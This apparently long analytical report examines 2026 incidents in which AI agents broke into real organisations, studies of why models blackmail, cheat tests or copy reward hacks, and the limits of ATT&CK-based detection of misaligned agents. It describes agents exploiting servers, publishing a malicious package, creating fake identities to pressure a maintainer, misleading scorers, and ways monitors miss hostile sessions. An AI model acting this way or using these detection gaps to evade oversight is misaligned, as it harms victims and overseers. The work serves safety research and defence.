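The main difference Hugging Face noticed was speed. It reports that AI agents increase "the number of paths an attacker can test" and how quickly the attacker can replace those that fail. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). A human intruder who failed this often would probably have given up or changed targets, but the agents lost very little by failing.

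The agents also repeated attacks that had already worked. After the first agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose files, others did the same in separate runs. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol later reproduced the exploit for running commands and used it on another server. A small human team would usually share the access it already had, but repeating the break-in made some sense for agents that had to finish separate tasks. It also let them check another agent's claim.

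The agents were unusually careful with destructive commands. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Forlini that every destructive command they sent to the company's cloud services was a simulation, which tests an action without carrying it out. He took this as a sign that the agents weren't trying to break anything. Careful human intruders can also use simulated commands to find out what an account is allowed to do, so the agents' caution is weaker evidence of a non-human attacker than their speed or repetition.

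### Other unauthorised intrusions in 2026

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, involving six runs, in which Claude models broke into real organisations. The models were told to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden flag. They were also told that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

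Anthropic says its models attacked unauthorised targets with "basic and well-known" techniques, and did not find or exploit any complex vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, then broke into one company's application by reading exposed credentials and using SQL injection. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

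In the third case, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling a fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. After a long effort to get the email address it needed for an account on a public registry, it published a malicious package there under the missing package's name. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Publishing malicious packages is a documented way to attack through a supplier, so only the details were new.

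These models had been told to attack, and they mostly thought that their targets were part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but convinced itself otherwise. Only the research model stopped, after it had already broken in. The cases are good evidence that models use simple techniques when those are enough, but they are less informative than the Hugging Face attack about a model that knowingly acts against its operators.

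The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave agents internet access for a cybersecurity exercise, with the developers' filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. AISI had never before seen a model target real people in this way. It describes the agents' behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new".

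The behaviour was new for a model, but human attackers had already done something very similar. An unidentified contributor spent about two years gaining the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression program, while apparently fake accounts pressed the maintainer to share control. A backdoor in the software came to light in 2024. A defender who knew that case would have recognised the agent's approach. Reports that call a model's behaviour "novel" often mean that no model had done it before, which is a much lower standard than the technique itself being new.

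One of AISI's agents also left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it left behind. This happened on a much smaller scale than at OpenAI. But most of the unsanctioned actions came from an Anthropic model, so cooperation between agents may not be limited to OpenAI's research model.

| Level of novelty | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's three cases | AISI's tests |
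|---|---|---|---|
| New flaw or target | Several unknown flaws, mostly of familiar types | No complex flaws; mainly weak passwords and exposed systems | None among the main behaviours AISI describes |
| New procedure | Yes, including roundabout routes through public web services | Slight, in how Mythos 5 got its package published | Some, in the details of the fake identities |
| New technique | None clearly established | None | None clearly established |
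| New orchestration | Yes; about 1,200 agents organised themselves | No; the runs were separate | Slight; agents left messages and accounts for later ones |

### An escape that researchers asked for

In one test, Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape from a sandbox. The model developed what its *system card*, the report that accompanies a new model, calls a "moderately sophisticated" exploit, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). That phrase describes how hard the exploit was to develop, not whether its general method was new. The model then published details of what it had done, which nobody had asked it to do. Because researchers told the model to escape, the test is more evidence of what it can do than of what it would choose to do.

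### How far the Hugging Face case applies to other models

The agents' task was to write exploits, so they were already working on ways to attack software. A model doing office work might not use the same methods. In experiments after the incident with the instructions and surrounding software from its public products, OpenAI found that attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100.

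The behaviour began during training in May, with a spreadsheet task rather than an exploit task. An agent could not open some of the files it needed, so it tried to reach them through Artifactory with a well-known type of attack, but failed. By the end of the month, other agents had got onto the internet this way. OpenAI found that such probing increased over one of the training runs behind the research model, partly because agents that succeeded this way had been rewarded. Whether an agent can finish its task as intended may therefore matter more than whether the task is about hacking.

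The outside investigation was also limited. It addressed seven questions that OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on, and nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, which left out the earlier training and the later attack on OpenAI's own servers. The investigators spent six days at the company. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the two models in the attack, and they warn that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the agents' point of view. They could not run the main research model. The Decoder reports that METR considers running the model necessary for finding the root cause of such an incident, because investigators need to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations.

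Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. The agents were trying to pass a test, and many turned away from Hugging Face when they found nothing useful there about the scorer. A model with a settled hostile aim would have had different reasons to continue, and might have used its access to destroy data or stay in the network.

It would probably also have been quieter. The agents tried to mislead the automated scorer far more often than they tried to mislead people. In late June, their scanning set off an alert at OpenAI, where staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but decided they did not need to stop it. In early July, the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. The incident is therefore good evidence of the methods capable agents use when they want something quickly and pay little attention to who might be watching, but much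 weaker evidence of what a model would do if it expected its operators to shut it down as soon as they noticed what it was doing.

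## Whether models take their attacks from their training data

The agents that broke into Hugging Face mostly used techniques that people had already written about. According to the reuse view, this is because a language model learned about hacking by reading, so it attacks in the ways it read about. That explanation combines three claims, and each needs different evidence.

The copying claim is that a model reproduces a particular documented attack. The application claim is that it uses a general technique it has read about and works out the details itself. The disposition claim is that text about misbehaving AI made the model more inclined to misbehave.

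| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The model's actions closely match a training document | The actions work but match no document |
| Application | A model trained without any text about a technique never uses it, but an otherwise identical model does | The model trained without the text uses the technique anyway |
| Disposition | Adding or removing text about AI changes how often a model misbehaves | The text makes no difference, or later training cancels its effect |

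Any of these claims could be true without the others. A model might learn from science fiction that AIs resist being shut down, and then resist in a way that no story describes. The disposition claim affects how likely an attack is, while the other two affect what it would look like. Researchers have tested the disposition claim much more directly than the other two, probably because counting how often a model misbehaves is easier than finding out where it got a method.

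### Text about AI and the inclination to misbehave

In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this and concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. That training consisted mostly of chat conversations and did not prepare the models to act on their own with software tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the models fell back on what they had learned in *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The researchers also considered whether training meant to make the models behave well had accidentally encouraged blackmail, and whether the behaviour had spread from training in other skills.

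One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that, under another name, the model played a character from a story instead of the character it had learned in safety training.

They also gave Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests that gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They counted the training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

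| Extra training | Tokens | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar scenarios | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

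The advice conversations are the most informative because they looked nothing like the tests. In them, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Training on these conversations also improved the model's results in a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on examples similar to the tests improved behaviour in other situations less.

An experiment by Kutasov and colleagues bears more directly on the disposition claim. They trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefit of such documents lasted through later training by trial and error.

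This is strong evidence that text can change a model's disposition, but weaker evidence that text caused the original problem, since a remedy can work without reversing the cause. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude most likely learned to expect bad behaviour from AIs from science fiction in its training data, but they did not test this by training a model without science fiction.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to doing that. They compared four models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens and much smaller than today's leading models. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AIs behaving badly in one case and well in the other. The researchers then gave the models 4,174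 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions, one of them misaligned. The artificial documents covered the situations in only some of these questions.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
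| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The drop after removing discussion of AI supports the disposition claim quite well. Adding more stories about bad AI had a much smaller effect, which did not extend to other situations. Guessing would produce a misaligned choice half the time, so a score of 51% doesn't show that the model preferred to misbehave. After the kind of training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the model trained on the extra stories misbehaved less than the one trained on ordinary text, though Tice and colleagues found other ways of adding such documents that caused a lasting increase in misbehavior.

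The documents about good behaviour had a larger and more durable effect. When both models had the same further training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

A model could become misaligned because of what its training rewards, even if its training data contained no stories about rogue AIs. OpenAI's research model probed its surroundings more often partly because training had rewarded agents that succeeded by doing so. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat on training tasks that reward cheating.

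### Tracing a model's output to its training data

To test the copying and application claims, researchers need to know which documents influenced what a model did. The best-known attempt is by Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. An influence function estimates how much more likely a model would be to produce a certain output if its training had given slightly more weight to a certain passage. In simplified form, the score is:

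influence = ∇log p(output)ᵀ × (G + λI)⁻¹ × ∇log p(passage)

Each ∇log p term is the direction in which moving the model's internal settings would make that text more likely. The score is high when the two directions agree. Some movements change the model's behaviour much more than others, and the middle term corrects for this. G measures the model's sensitivity to these changes, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable.

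In one example, a user asked an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and it refused on the grounds that it enjoyed "living and learning". For a model with 52 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts), the training passage that most influenced the answer came from a novel in which a computer called Hal seems lonely and pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay. The next most influential was about a man close to death in a desert. Neither passage shared much wording with the answer. For a model about a sixtieth of the size, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but were unrelated to its meaning, including one about bishops in colonial America.

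Grosse and colleagues found no clear case of the assistant copying a whole sentence or paragraph from its training data in its ordinary answers. Their method could detect copying, since it found the originals when they tested it on famous texts such as the Gettysburg Address. Many training passages each had a small influence on a typical answer.

This is evidence against the copying claim and fits the application claim better. If attacks work the same way, a defender who searched the training data probably couldn't trace a model's attack to any single document. Attacks may differ from conversation, though, because a command often has only one correct form. A standard command would match thousands of documents even if the agent had copied none of them, so a match would be weak evidence of where the plan came from.

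The method could miss documents that influenced the model. Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the training data and did not cover the later stages of training. Influence scores also fell sharply when a passage gave the same information in a different order. The models they studied are old, and the larger one had already begun to draw on themes rather than wording. Newer models may draw on their training data even more abstractly.

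Later researchers have developed other ways to trace outputs. *TRACEALIGN* (2025) describes an index for searching pretraining data to find the most probable origins of a model's unsafe answers. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) deals with tracing behaviour that a model learned by trial and error. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) applies tracing to models that become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone could pick whichever method supported the answer they wanted.

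No public study appears to have traced an AI agent's attempt at sabotage or data theft to particular training documents. The shutdown example may be the closest, but there the model only stated a preference. Tracing an attack would be harder because an agent takes many actions, each of which depends on how the network responded to the last. Outside researchers also rarely have access to the training data of the most capable models.

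### Whether trial and error creates new strategies

After pretraining, developers put models through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Schneier's best examples of inhuman problem-solving came from systems that learned this way. If reinforcement learning only strengthens strategies a language model already picked up from text, the model's attacks should stay close to what people have written, but training data is a worse guide for predicting its attacks if reinforcement learning creates new strategies.

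Some results suggest that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens abilities a model already has. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that it made a model more reliable but slightly narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. The model's success rate on its first attempt rose by about two percentage points, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three points. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can teach a model which strategy from its pretraining data to use for which problem.

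Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, argue that it can do more than this. They made up a simple language with rules for replacing strings of letters with single letters, so that they could check every step a model took. They first trained a small model on individual replacements. Then they used reinforcement learning to teach it to reduce a long string to a target letter, rewarding it only for reaching that letter. On harder problems, the step-by-step solution exceeded the model's output limit, so the model had to find a shorter one.

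Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts, because it had learned shortcuts that combined several replacements. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model could learn to turn "bae" directly into "a". It reused many of these shortcuts on later problems.

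The shortcuts appeared reliably only when the pretraining examples contained replacements that followed one another. A model pretrained on a similar number of replacements, but with fewer in sequence, developed shortcuts to a lesser extent.

The researchers found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, a language model, to simplify logic circuits. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved problems at the difficulty levels that needed shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts, it solved 27 of 40 problems at the easiest of these levels and 4 of 40 at the hardest. On seven of nine test circuits, it also correctly used a shortcut that it had neither seen nor needed in training.

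These findings conflict less than they seem to. Abdulsalam and colleagues write, "The base model provides the ingredients; RL builds the procedures." If the same is true of hacking, reinforcement learning would produce new combinations of documented techniques, much as the orchestration view predicts.

But the experiment could not have produced a completely new kind of step, because every valid shortcut had to be equivalent to some combination of the original rules, and the researchers classified anything else as an error. Real computer systems have no such complete list of rules, so an action that nobody planned for may work, and reinforcement learning would then reward it. The experiment therefore supports the orchestration view but gives little evidence against the departure view.

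### Tests that suggest the aim or the method

Control evaluations record models attempting harmful actions, but published results give more evidence about how often models attempt sabotage or data theft than about where the attempts come from. Kutasov and colleagues do address the source, and attribute the attempts largely to expectations from pretraining.

A deeper problem is that the designers of these tests often supply the aim, the method or both. Kutasov and colleagues describe scenarios that give a model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one blackmail test, the model reads emails revealing that an employee plans to wipe it and is having an affair. The model can do little except send emails. If it blackmails him, that shows it was willing to use a method the designers had already chosen.

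Such tests can make reuse look more common than it would be elsewhere. Designers tend to build scenarios around kinds of misconduct they already know about, so a model that misbehaves in them will do something familiar. Kutasov and colleagues also suspect that Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story. If so, its behaviour partly reflects how such stories usually continue. An agent with the same disposition but a vague goal and a whole network to explore might act quite differently.

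A more informative test would leave the aim open and offer several workable methods, including some that no catalogue lists. The model's choice would then be evidence of whether it reuses documented attacks. But researchers would need a model that misbehaves without encouragement, and they might have to run a very large number of tests before one did. They would also have to make a workable undocumented method available without hinting at it.

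### Invention in mathematics

If models could only recombine what they had read, the application claim would be true almost by default. Until recently, AI's results in mathematics were consistent with that limit. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's work on mathematics, as saying that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new".

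*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, an August 2026 essay on Schneier's website, sorted AI's advances into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. The mathematician Timothy Gowers made a similar point, according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. A counterexample is a single object that breaks a supposed rule, so a model can sometimes find one by searching well.

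These descriptions no longer fit. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the most famous open problems in theoretical computer science. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains that, roughly, the conjecture says problems in which many constraints have to hold at once can be extremely hard to solve, even if a poor approximation would do. A computer has checked a version of the proof.

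Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, wrote that this one "invents a completely new bizarre code" (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). A code here is a mathematical way of representing information, not software. She had expected a proof to use a more natural code, and still thinks such a proof may exist. Aaronson lists other results from the same release, including a faster way to multiply matrices that takes "a completely different approach" from earlier ones.

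Models trained on human writing can therefore produce methods that experts had not thought of. This undermines the strongest form of the reuse view, which says they can't. But how new the proof is depends on how broadly it is described, as it does with attacks. Earlier work in the field also used special codes and ways of testing them, and the AI's proof cites a lot of previous research.

Mathematics also differs from hacking in ways that make invention easier. A model can try thousands of ideas for a proof in private and use a checking program to test whether the final version is correct. On a live network, a failed attempt may set off an alert, and the reason it failed may be unclear. The closest equivalent in hacking is searching for flaws in a program that the attacker can download and test privately. This is also where AI has found the most new material so far, mostly new examples of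 familiar flaws.

The goals differ too. Aaronson says the mathematicians most affected are those who cared about "crisply-stated problems". Escaping from a sandbox is fairly close to such a problem, because the agent either gets out or doesn't. Staying unnoticed inside a company for months is much less clearly defined, and depends partly on how people react.

Mathematical results are even weaker evidence of what a model would choose to do. In the Unique Games result, the model had to find something new because the known approaches had not produced a proof. This makes it more plausible that a capable model would invent a technique if every known one failed, but gives little reason to expect it to invent one when it could use an exposed password.

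### Copying from other agents

An agent can also learn a method from another agent, rather than learning it in training or inventing it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. The agents wrote code to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Their instructions forbade cheating and required them to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

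Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could see their teammates' code and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This happened even though the networks did not label any work as accepted.

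The agents could have learned from their teammates how to cheat, or they could have inferred that cheating was acceptable. Some results suggest the second explanation. In one experiment, agents working alone saw no example of a cheat, only a sentence explaining that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Thirty of these 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who did not see the sentence. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

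However, 68% is far above the rate for agents working alone, which suggests that seeing a working method also mattered. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who saw them cheated anyway. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so they seem to have copied the idea and worked out the details themselves.

Cheating did not always carry over to new tasks. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

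Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Other Anthropic models may behave differently, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

These experiments covered only programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The cheat was also easy enough that some agents devised it unaided. Permission may therefore have mattered more than it would in a real attack, where finding a method can take hours. Learning a hard-to-find method from another agent saves much more effort, as it did for the agents that shared exploits in the attack on Hugging Face.

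Copying also limits how much any one incident can reveal about models in general. The 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face are closer to one observation than to 700, because agents that follow whichever one succeeds first are not choosing their methods independently. The same group might have used an entirely familiar method or an entirely new one, depending on what the first successful agent found.

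## How well catalogues of attacker behaviour support detection

AI agents have so far mostly used techniques that ATT&CK already lists. This helps defenders only if they can catch documented techniques, which they often can't. An independent study of three commercial security products found that each had rules for only about half of ATT&CK's techniques. A rule for a technique also doesn't necessarily catch every version of it. AI agents make detection harder because much of their ordinary work looks like techniques in the catalogue.

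### From catalogue entry to human decision

An ATT&CK entry describes what attackers do, and turning it into a working alert takes several more steps. MITRE now does some of this work. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* reports that the October 2025 release added *detection strategies* (general approaches to detecting a technique) and *analytics* (specific to one platform, such as Windows). According to MITRE, the October 2026 release has 703 strategies and 1,770 analytics for company networks and cloud services. There is about one strategy for each technique or sub-technique.

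Security companies and their customers then write the detection rules. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues describe a rule as a search query for a known kind of attacker behaviour. One of their examples raises an alert when somebody uses a particular Windows utility to erase system logs, except in a few cases where administrators do this legitimately. An attacker who erased the logs with a different program would be using the same technique but would not trigger the rule.

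The person who writes a detection rule usually chooses its ATT&CK label by personal judgement. Many products also score each rule for how much damage the activity it detects could do or how likely an alert is to be real. Analysts use the scores to decide which alerts to look at first, and they can switch off a rule that causes too many false alarms.

Finally, a person has to decide whether the activity needs a response. OpenAI's staff decided that their agents' scanning didn't need one, and about two weeks later the agents broke into Hugging Face.

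### How many techniques have rules

In a study presented at USENIX Security in 2024, Virkud and colleagues compared 2,251 detection rules from Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, as they stood in October 2022, with the 191 techniques then in ATT&CK. Carbon Black's rules covered 55% of the techniques, Splunk's 52% and Elastic's 48%. Fifty-three techniques (28%) had no rule in any of the three. Sigma, a free collection of rules written by many contributors, covered 79%, but its rules may not all have gone through the same quality checks.

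Coverage was much lower, at 25% for Splunk and 26% for Elastic, when the researchers counted only rules that the companies rated as high risk. Carbon Black does not publish risk ratings, but counting only its high-severity rules reduced its coverage less, to 46%.

Coverage also varied between tactics. The table shows six of the 14.

| Attacker's goal | Techniques in ATT&CK | Covered by all three products | Covered by at least one |
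|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Gaining higher privileges | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Looking around the network | 30 | 8 | 24 |
| Moving to other computers | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Collecting data | 17 | 4 | 12 |
| Sending data out | 9 | 1 | 4 |

A misaligned model that starts inside the company could skip some of the early stages. If its own account could read the target data, most of its actions would fall under the last few goals in the table, where the products had fewer rules in common.

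Some of these gaps are probably differences in labelling rather than in detection. Virkud and colleagues found 37 specific threats, such as a piece of malware or a hacking group, that appeared in the rules of at least two of the products. For 19 of them, the products had no ATT&CK label in common, and the labels matched completely for only one. Splunk and Elastic also had almost identical rules for suspicious use of a tool that looks up internet addresses, but Splunk labelled this activity as sending out stolen data, while Elastic labelled it as communicating with an infected computer. An analyst's conclusion about an attacker's goal could therefore depend on which product the company had bought.

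The researchers also read MITRE's descriptions of the 53 techniques to see why no rules covered them. For 21 techniques, the suggested detection method was ineffective, often because it would cause too many false alarms. Another 13 targeted equipment other than the computers these products monitor. Nine depended on which services a customer used, which a security company writing rules for everybody can't know. The companies may have been right to leave many of the gaps, since filling them could have meant adding poor rules.

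These figures are four years old, and no later study appears to have repeated the count. ATT&CK and the products have both changed a good deal since, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The reasons for the gaps have probably changed less, because many of them concern what a detection rule can observe.

### Covering a technique without covering its procedures

Virkud and colleagues argue that coverage is a poor measure of security because rules are labelled by ATT&CK technique but detect procedures, the specific ways of carrying out a technique. A technique may have an unlimited number of procedures, and a single rule for one of them is enough to count the technique as covered. Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique, in which attackers run malicious code through a trusted program. About a tenth of techniques had only one rule in a given product, yet a coverage chart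 would show them as covered too.

Customers can easily misread such charts. Staff at a company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that their customers took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure". In its guidance, MITRE warns against treating its catalogue as a checklist and assuming that detecting one way of performing a technique is enough.

Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, asks what it means when a security team colours a technique green on its chart. In September 2026, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense proposed a better measure called *implementation coverage*, which is the number of distinct ways of performing a technique that a detection rule can observe (*Summiting the Pyramid*, 2026). If there were five ways to erase logs and a rule could observe one, the technique would be green on an ordinary chart but would score only one out of five on the new measure. The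 project also rates detection quality, which depends on how precise the signals are and how well they hold up when an attacker changes methods.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* applies these measures to 144 Sigma rules that use Windows security logs. It concludes that ATT&CK labels alone don't show how deep or good the coverage is. This agrees with the earlier study.

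Implementation coverage matters for misaligned models because new procedures are much more common than new techniques, both in human attacks and in the incidents with AI agents. However, defenders can measure coverage only against the ways of performing a technique that somebody has thought of, so a model that found a sixth way to erase logs could escape a rule that detects all five known ways.

### Why most alerts would be false

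Even a rule that detects nearly every hostile action can be hard to use if hostile actions are rare, because most of its alerts may be false. Suppose a company runs one million agent sessions, of which ten are hostile. Its detection system raises an alert for 90% of hostile sessions and 0.1% of the others. It will flag nine hostile sessions and about 1,000 ordinary ones, so only about 0.9% of its alerts will be correct.

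The general formula is:

P(hostile | alert) = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of sessions that are hostile, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. The next table changes one rate at a time.

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
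| 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |
| 90% | 1% | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |

Cutting false alarms tenfold makes each alert about nine times as likely to be true, while perfect detection barely improves that likelihood. At ten minutes per alert, an analyst would need 168 hours, or about a month of full-time work, to review the 1,009 alerts in the first row. The 10,009 alerts in the last row would take about ten months. An analyst who has dismissed a hundred false alerts in a row may also pay less attention to the next one.

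The numbers are invented, and nobody knows what share of real agent sessions is hostile. But the same problem appears whenever that share is much smaller than the false alarm rate.

The last row may be the most realistic for AI agents, because their ordinary work includes so many listed techniques. A rule that flags running commands or reading configuration files might raise an alert a few times a year on an accountant's computer, but could raise one every hour on a machine where agents work all day.

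A company could reduce the noise by exempting its approved agents from these rules, but this would hide a misaligned model along with the harmless ones. Elastic advises against such blanket trust and recommends adjusting the noisiest rules to each machine's role, while keeping the rules for the most serious outcomes active even when an approved agent or coding assistant is responsible.

Adding rules to improve coverage can also make the problem worse. If a company used 50 rules, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm per session, nearly 5% of ordinary sessions, or about 49,000 of the million, would set off at least one.

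Combining signals works better if their errors are independent, though real errors seldom are. Suppose the company acts only when two rules both raise an alert, and each has the original rates of 90% and 0.1%. If their errors were independent, the company would flag about eight hostile sessions and one ordinary one. But an agent asked to repair a server might have good reasons to read stored credentials and connect to an unfamiliar machine in the same session. A hostile session could look the same in the system records and differ only in what the agent had been told to do.

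### How Hugging Face noticed the intrusion

Hugging Face's monitoring system uses a language model to separate real warnings from everyday noise in security records. The company reports that "the correlation of those signals" flagged the break-in by OpenAI's agents. It doesn't specify in its disclosure whether the signals came from ordinary detection rules, so the case doesn't show how much those rules contributed.

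Human response seems to have been a weak point. The agents did much of their work on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face shut them out on the Monday. Hugging Face has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that a warning may have gone unanswered over the weekend.

Hugging Face also used AI agents to work out what had happened. The agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually have taken days. The company had first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own servers. Defenders who rely on AI to keep up with an attacker may therefore lose time if they haven't chosen a suitable model in advance.

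#### Elastic's comparison with existing rules

After Hugging Face published its timeline, Elastic matched the stages of the intrusion to rules in its own products. It listed about 50 rules and eight ATT&CK techniques and sub-techniques. Many of the rules detect outcomes that an intruder needs, however the intrusion began. For example, some raise an alert when a program that should only process data starts running commands, or when someone uses cloud credentials from a new place. Such rules could work even though the agents got in through a previously unknown flaw.

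This is useful evidence that familiar rules apply to an attack by AI agents, but it has serious limits. Elastic sells the products that run these rules. It made the comparison after the attack, from public accounts, and used mock data when it replayed the attack through its software. It says it does not claim to cover everything the agents tried, or agent software built to evade its rules.

The comparison shows that relevant rules exist, but not that they would have raised alerts on Hugging Face's servers. It also gives no false alarm rate, so readers cannot tell whether any alerts would have stood out from a normal week's false alarms.

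Elastic's account and Hugging Face's are compatible. Elastic notes that individual rules might have scattered the signals among background noise, and it recommends using a language model to group alerts into a single description of an attack. If the detection worked that way, the agents' use of old techniques helped the defenders only because a second system grouped the alerts.

#### What OpenAI noticed

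OpenAI was slower to understand what its agents had done. Willison (2026) describes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* how OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to revoke some exposed credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI then realised that the break-in Hugging Face had announced was the one OpenAI was investigating.

OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. OpenAI is judging its own system after the event, so its claim deserves the same caution as Elastic's. If OpenAI is right, the operator of a misaligned model may have a better chance of noticing an attack than the victim, because the operator can monitor the model as well as the network.

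### What MITRE has added for AI agents

MITRE's two catalogues now include much more about AI, though most of the additions concern people who attack AI systems or use them as tools. In September 2025, MITRE added a set of techniques focused on agents to ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It also began to record how strong the evidence is for each ATLAS entry. The lowest level, "feasible", covers techniques that have worked only in research, so ATLAS, unlike ATT&CK, can list a technique before any criminal has used it.

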